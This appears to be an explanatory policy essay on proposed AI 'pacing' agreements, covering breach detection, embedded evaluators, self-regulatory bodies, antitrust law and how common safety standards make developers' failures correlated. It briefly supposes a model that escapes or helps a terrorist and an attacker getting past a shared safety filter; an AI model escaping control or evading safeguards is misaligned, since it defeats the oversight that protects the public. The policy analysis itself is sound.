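Developers could promise to be cautious if their rivals do the same. Suppose that if three developers all tested for two extra months, each would lose $50 million in delayed sales but avoid $100 million in expected losses (invented figures), so each would gain $50 million from the agreement. A developer that secretly released early could take $200 million in sales from the others over the two months. If the others found out after six days and released too, it would gain only about $20 million and lose the $50 million the agreement was worth. Whether the agreement lasts therefore depends on how quickly the others can detect a breach.

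Amodei proposed such an agreement on 12 September 2026 in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, the plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each developer with access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into software would have to pass certain checks before its development continued. The limits would eventually extend to countries such as China.

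The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding abilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing.

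Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb the country's AI development. However, six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe it as voluntary in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord includes internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and the White House was considering making it binding. These measures could improve each company's controls without slowing the companies down.

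On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals. Anthropic had just postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei, its chief executive, asked Congress to require outside testing and embedded evaluators and to slow the development of the most powerful models. OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. According to UA.News, OpenAI did not explain the government's role or the consequences for companies that broke the rules.

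OpenAI's thresholds need a common measure of ability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that developers calculate it differently.

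Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 pieces and gives each correct piece a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. Another divides it into 200 smaller pieces and gives each a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. The second looks twice as good, although both assign the whole passage the same probability. Measuring perplexity per character would solve this. But a model may learn to hack in later training without getting better at predicting text, so perplexity alone could miss a dangerous ability.

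### Who would check

Outsiders can't easily verify a slowdown in AI development. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, compares this with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from afar. Similarly, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

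Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, argues that permanent evaluators would also make voluntary agreements work better. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers are not giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

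Evaluators may also lack independence from the developers they assess. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, says Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also alleges ties between METR and Anthropic through one of METR's funders, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from a developer has a strong reason not to offend it. A regulator could reduce this conflict by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a charge on all developers.

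The developers may instead set up their own body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to create one without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* warns about self-regulation by citing the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. But Boeing and Airbus had no agreement to check each other, so the case shows the danger of trusting one company under pressure more than that of a joint body.

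*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes supervised self-regulation modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under a government agency's oversight. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. Developers would fund the body, which could then pay market wages, and they could lend it staff to help write audit rules. The body could require outside experts to test a model before its release. Developers might still capture such a body, but the paper argues that they already influence policy through lobbying that the public cannot see.

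### Competition law and firms outside the agreement

An agreement among developers to release models more slowly resembles a cartel's agreement to produce less. American courts treat an agreement between competitors that does nothing but limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected a public-safety defence from engineers who had agreed not to bid against one another on price. If the limit is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight expects a court to view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research jointly while each developer sets its own timetable.

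In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competition law might prevent even a verified pause. Amodei has since asked for government mediation or a waiver. Embedded evaluators don't require an agreement between competitors. An agreement to keep spare capacity would probably be easier to defend than one to slow down, because it increases what developers can supply in a shortage.

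Legal suspicion of agreements among rivals is reasonable, since developers could use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. A waiver could reduce that danger by covering only specified safety checks, expiring after a fixed period and excluding any discussion of prices.

Even a lawful agreement would leave some developers out. SpaceXAI and Meta are not among the three companies planning the new standards body, and no American law can make Chinese developers join. The race models differ on whether one careless outsider would cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Amodei wants to use export controls on chips to keep Chinese developers from catching up during a slowdown. The New Indian Express article describes a model of a two-player race in which the trailing player stops exploiting the leader's pause when it sees a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, not when it has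 fewer chips. That would make sharing incident data with China more useful than Amodei's plan implies.

### When one standard makes developers alike

Requirements, payments and agreements usually come with a common standard, which can make developers more alike. Romano sees the same danger in harmonised bank rules. Suppose a rule cuts each developer's yearly risk of a severe failure from 2% to 1%, but raises β because all three adopt the same safeguard. As before, society loses $1 billion when one developer fails alone and $100 billion when all three fail together.

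| | Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Expected yearly loss to society |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 10% | $254m |
| With the rule | 10% | $127m |
| With the rule | 20% | $224m |
| With the rule | 40% | $418m |

The rule reduces the expected loss as long as β stays below about 23%. Above that, society would be better off with developers that are less reliable but less alike.

When one faulty model can cause a disaster, however, a higher β lowers the chance that at least one developer fails, for a given level of individual risk. Similarity is therefore a serious drawback for services that back one another up, but it can be an advantage when the danger is a model that escapes or helps a terrorist, unless several such failures at once do far more damage than one.

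How a rule is written affects how similar developers' safeguards become. A rule might require every developer to use a particular filter. An inspector can easily check this, but an attacker who gets past the filter at one developer can get past it at all of them. If the rule instead requires a result, such as experts failing to obtain dangerous instructions in 500 hours of trying, developers can use different safeguards, though they may all prepare for the same test.

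The EU's Code allows developers to replace listed security measures with others that achieve the same objective. But it expects them to keep up with the state of the art and encourages them to share testing methods and infrastructure, which could give them the same blind spots.

Rules that specify a result work best for outages, because a regulator can have a developer disconnect a supplier and count the customers the developer still serves. Nobody can directly observe whether a developer has reduced the risk of a disaster from once in 500 years to once in 1,000, so regulators have to rely on methods and tests for that, and should make sure that these differ between developers.

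One way is to use different evaluators. Suppose three developers' models share a flaw, and any evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it (an invented figure). If one evaluator checks all three models, the flaw goes unnoticed 20% of the time. If each developer has its own evaluator and they must share their findings, the flaw goes unnoticed only when all three evaluators miss it, which happens 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent. Evaluators trained in the same methods would do worse, but probably still better than a single one.

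### Fewer developers or more

Rules also affect how many developers there are. The American Conservative article argues that heavy regulation would help established companies by imposing costs that newcomers cannot afford. Amodei's proposed revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most small firms, but a newcomer that caught up with the leaders would bear the full cost.

Keeping services running depends most on how different the developers are. In the beta-factor example, a second developer is a valuable backup, but a third or fourth with the same common cause of failure adds little. A fourth that shared no supplier, software or training method with the others would cut the yearly chance that all fail from about 2,000 in a million to about 80, even if it failed twice as often as each of the others.

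For disasters that one model can cause, having fewer developers is safer if each remains equally careful. With β at 10% and each developer's yearly risk at 2%, going from three developers to two lowers the yearly chance that at least one fails from 5.5% to 3.8%. A small group would also find it easier to reach an agreement and notice when someone broke it. But if the remaining two became less careful and each one's risk rose to 3%, the chance would be 5.6%, slightly higher than with the original three.
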